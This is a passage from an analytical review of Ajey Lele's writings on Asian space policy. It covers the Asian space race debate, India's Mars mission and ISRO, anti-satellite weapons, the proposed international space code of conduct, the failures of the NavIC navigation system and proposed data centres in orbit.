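Lele expected some of the American weapons to be ready in about 18 months, but there is no public evidence that the United States ever deployed them. He was more accurate about China, which he said was campaigning for a ban on space weapons while quietly developing ways to destroy satellites. In January 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile.

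By October 2009 Lele thought India could copy part of China's space diplomacy. China had agreed to lend Pakistan $200 million for a satellite and had promised to help Bolivia start a space programme. In *Space Technology and Soft-Power*, published by IDSA, he argued that China was gaining friends, markets and access to natural resources. He advised India to help countries without space programmes for political reasons as well as to sell them launches.

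He called this soft power, the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for getting what one wants through attraction and persuasion. Lending money to gain access to resources is closer to buying influence than attracting it. But his advice doesn't depend on the label, since a country that relies on India for its satellite has a reason to stay on good terms. Lele returned to the idea in November 2012, asking whether India had missed an opportunity when China agreed to launch a satellite for Sri Lanka, according to IDSA's list of his commentaries. His 2024 article on Southeast Asia made a similar case.

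### Asian Space Race

In *Asian Space Race*, Lele (2012) asks whether Asian countries are pursuing separate goals in space or trying to outdo each other. Springer published the book in October 2012 but dated the copyright 2013, so references to it give both years.

China, Japan, India and Pakistan each have a chapter. Other chapters group Iran with Israel, the two Koreas with Taiwan, and Indonesia with Malaysia and Vietnam. Lele leaves out Russia because it sees itself as European and its programme is too advanced to compare with those of developing countries, according to a review by CLAWS, an Indian think tank on land warfare.

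Lele divides these countries into those that can launch satellites and those that mainly own them. He puts China, India and Japan in the first group, along with Israel and Iran to some extent, and South Korea and Malaysia in the second. The difference matters because a rocket that can reach orbit shares much of its technology with a long-range missile, and because a country without such a rocket needs another country's help to replace a satellite. The grouping soon went out of date, as North Korea reached orbit in December 2012 and South Korea followed in January 2013 with a rocket it had developed jointly with Russia.

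In IDSA's *Asian Space Race*, Lele also compares the programmes by subject, including missiles, satellite navigation, missions to the Moon and Mars, space stations and soft power. For the Moon, he compares the Chinese, Japanese and Indian missions by their instruments, tracking networks and results. He discusses militarisation, such as using satellites to direct troops, separately from weaponisation, which means putting weapons in orbit or attacking satellites. He also considers what drives the programmes and sketches several possible futures, including a "wild card" called "Star Wars".

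He concludes that a race is possible but "presently fairly diminutive". The astronomy blogger Kadri (2014), however, thought the book showed several races, in which neighbours competed more over rockets and surveillance satellites than over the Moon or Mars. The CLAWS reviewer argues that events since publication, including India's 2019 anti-satellite test and China's work on similar weapons, point to an imminent race. Neither review comes from an academic journal, though Space Policy, a leading journal in the field, was looking for someone to review the book in 2013.

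### The case for a race

James Clay Moltz, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, published *Asia's Space Race* in the same year as Lele's book. It covers 14 countries, including Australia and Singapore but not Iran or Israel, according to a review in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Moltz found that Asia's space powers shared little information and preferred to solve problems alone, whereas European countries had pooled their efforts in a joint agency.

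Moltz had already argued in the journal Nature that a race was beginning despite governments' denials, according to *National security expert warns of Asian space race* (2011). He said officials in several countries were watching their neighbours closely and concerned about "relative prestige", International Business Times reported. He also worried that the competition could become an arms race, because civilian programmes in Japan and India had begun taking on military roles, according to the Naval Postgraduate School.

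The Australian analyst Morris Jones is more categorical. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he argues that China's astronaut programme caused panic in India's usually methodical one. His evidence is that India was about to test a capsule for astronauts before it had a reliable rocket to launch them. He accepts that practical needs account for much of Asia's activity in space, but thinks governments are also competing for prestige.

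Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a race. If it is enough for countries to watch their neighbours and care about prestige, almost any group of countries with space programmes is in a race. A stricter test is whether a country changes its plans because of a rival. Jones's example may pass, but India's timing alone doesn't prove it was reacting to China. Japan is a clearer case. North Korea's missile test over Japan in 1998 influenced its decision to acquire missile defences, and a 2008 law allowed it to use space for defence. But Japan was responding to a threat, which is different from competing to reach the Moon first.

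In *Beyond China*, Lele (2023) concedes more than he had before to the view that Asia is in a space race. He describes today's space races as contests in one-upmanship and displays of power, and expects competition in Asia to intensify. He thinks South Korea lost face when North Korea reached orbit first and will try to outshine it, and that Pakistan might develop weapons to use against Indian satellites. He expects Japan and India mostly to cooperate, though they might compete for commercial contracts. He still calls a race unnecessary and against the region's interests.

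The paper deliberately leaves out China's programme, so it can't show whether India is racing China, its most important rival. Lele also says that India has no programme for attacking satellites, although he mentions its 2019 anti-satellite test a few pages earlier. In *A new space race in Asia*, Rajagopalan (2018) gives China more weight, arguing that its rise had pushed India to work more closely with Japan, France and the United States.

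### Mars, the Moon and ISRO

*Mission Mars* (Lele, 2013) explains India's Mars mission. Springer published the 125-page book in July 2013, before the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) launched the orbiter on 5 November. The first part covers the science and politics of other countries' missions, and the second covers India's. Lele finds technological, economic and geopolitical reasons to go to Mars.

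Kadri (2013), in a favourable review titled *Mission Mars India's Quest For the Red Planet*, noted that Japan and China had both tried and failed to put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars. India so had a chance to be the first Asian country to succeed, and it did in September 2014. A contest to be first in Asia is much like the race that Lele had called small a year before the launch.

His short history of ISRO, *Institutions That Shaped Modern India: ISRO* (2020), attributes the agency's success to ingenuity, research and a willingness to do "more with less". Lele gives much of the credit to its early leaders, especially Satish Dhawan, who ran ISRO from 1972 to 1984. Dhawan set up specialised centres and gave project directors more authority, while coordinating their work towards a common goal such as building a satellite.

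Foust, who reviewed the book for The Space Review, notes that it mentions the chairmen after Dhawan only in passing. This makes it hard to judge Lele's claim that Dhawan "single-handedly" shaped the programme's course, since the Moon and Mars missions came decades later. The review is mostly favourable, but Lele writes regularly for the same magazine. In 2023 Lele published another popular book, on Chandrayaan-3, the mission that made India the fourth country to land a spacecraft safely on the Moon.

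### Rules for space

Lele's edited books deal mostly with protecting satellites. The first, the conference volume he edited with Gunjan Singh, came out in January 2009. *Space Security* (Gupta, Mallik and Lele, 2012) collects papers from a seminar that the institute held in March 2011. Lele's co-editors were Arvind Gupta, a diplomat, and Amitav Mallik, who had founded a government laser laboratory. Lele has no chapter of his own in the book, but he shares responsibility for the introduction.

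The contributors to IDSA's *Space Security* disagreed about whether India should build anti-satellite weapons, according to its introduction. Vinod Kumar doubted that an Indian weapon would deter China, and preferred missile defences that worked above the atmosphere and could also hit satellites. Deepak Sharma wanted India to put off space weapons for at least 10 to 15 years because of the expense, and to develop electronic warfare instead, which can include jamming a satellite's signals. India came closer to Kumar's advice in March 2019, when it destroyed one of its own satellites with a modified missile-defence interceptor.

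The editors reported agreement that India should use space for national security without weaponising it. They called for a published policy and a space security commission under the defence ministry. Kumar's advice seems incompatible with the ban on weaponisation, because an interceptor that can destroy a satellite is a space weapon whatever its main purpose.

Lele edited *Decoding the International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2012), about a voluntary code that the European Union had proposed in 2008. Countries that signed would declare their space activities and follow good practice, particularly by not deliberately creating debris. At orbital speed, even a small fragment can wreck a satellite, and China's 2007 anti-satellite test had created thousands of fragments.

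In the introduction to *Decoding the International Code of Conduct for Outer Space Activities* (2012), Lele argues that the five UN space treaties deal with particular issues and that no credible mechanism covers space security as a whole. The book begins with an exchange between Lele and Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Lele thought the code inadequate. In a paper, *Deliberating the Space Code of Conduct* (2012), he calls it an important step but says it could not fully achieve its aims, mainly because it lacked an accountability mechanism. For example, if a country blew up a satellite, others could complain that it had broken its word but could not penalise it.

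Supporters thought a voluntary code would still put moral pressure on governments and would be easier to achieve than a treaty. Gupta, who wrote the foreword, reported this argument and the objections. Many countries resented being left out of the drafting, Russia and China wanted a binding treaty, and India was likely to be cautious because the code might limit its freedom to test an anti-satellite weapon.

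Governments never adopted the code. Talks in New York broke down in July 2015, largely because many countries objected to negotiating outside the United Nations. Beard (2017) titled a law article about the code *Soft Law's Failure on the Horizon*. The code's failure does not show whether Lele was right about accountability, because no country ever had the chance to break it. In 2026 he made a similar complaint about the AI summit's declaration, which had no monitoring.

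Lele also edited *50 Years of the Outer Space Treaty* (2017). The treaty is binding, unlike the proposed code, but it still does not ban conventional weapons in orbit, a gap he identified in 2005.

### NavIC and data centres in orbit

NavIC is India's regional satellite navigation system. A receiver works out its position from the time that signals take to arrive from at least four satellites. It needs four because it has four unknowns to find, its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. The satellites' clocks must also be extremely accurate, because an error of one millionth of a second changes the measured distance by 300 metres.

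By March 2026 NavIC had only three working satellites. In *NavIC* (2026), published in The Space Review, Lele wrote that six of the 11 satellites launched for the system had failed completely or partly, many because of faulty Swiss-made atomic clocks. Another, launched in January 2025, never reached its intended orbit because an engine valve did not receive a command. He considered this a military as well as a civilian problem, because drones and guided weapons depend on navigation and China gives Pakistan military-grade signals from its BeiDou system. Three years earlier, in *Beyond China*, he had described NavIC as operational.

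Lele blamed poor planning as well as faulty equipment. India had been slow to replace old satellites and develop its own clocks, and some satellites had gone unused for years because ordinary users could not receive their signals. He asked whether success at the Moon and Mars had encouraged ISRO to pursue human spaceflight, a space station and a Venus mission before it had secured essential systems.

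His argument about planning is strong, because satellites wear out and an agency can schedule replacements. He offers less evidence that prestige missions were to blame, and no figures showing that they took money or engineers away from NavIC. He also says that the United States, Russia and China secured systems such as navigation before pursuing more symbolic missions. This is wrong about navigation. American astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969, 26 years before GPS was fully operational, though the US Navy already had a simpler system. China launched its first astronaut in 2003, nine years before BeiDou began serving the wider region.

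NavIC was still one satellite short at the end of July 2026, according to The Week's *Is NavIC setback a concern for India's national security and defence preparedness* (2026). Until the next satellite was ready, India's forces would have to keep using receivers that also pick up other countries' systems.

Lele had expressed similar priorities in January 2012, when he and Singh opposed "flashy projects like manned missions" that served only to raise nationalistic feelings, according to SpaceNews, and recommended programmes with economic or strategic benefits. But he had also praised the Moon mission for adding to India's soft power, and his popular books celebrate ISRO's achievements. By 2026 he was more worried about the possible drawbacks of such successes.

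Six weeks before the NavIC article, however, he had proposed another ambitious project in The Wire's *Space-based data centres*, recommending that ISRO and Indian companies develop a coordinated programme to build and run data centres in orbit. These would be networks of satellites carrying AI chips, with nearly constant solar power and no need for land or cooling water. He noted that India hosts almost 20 per cent of the world's data but has only 3 per cent of its data centre capacity.

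Lele acknowledged that data centres in space would make economic sense only if launch costs fell sharply, perhaps by the mid-2030s, and that the chips might need replacing every five or six years. He was too optimistic about cooling. Space has no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. A one-megawatt data centre with radiators at 27°C would need more than 1,000 square metres of panels, even if both sides radiated perfectly and no sunlight warmed them.

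Orbital data centres could count as strategic infrastructure, and private companies might pay for much of the work. But Lele does not say whether ISRO should start on them before it repairs NavIC.
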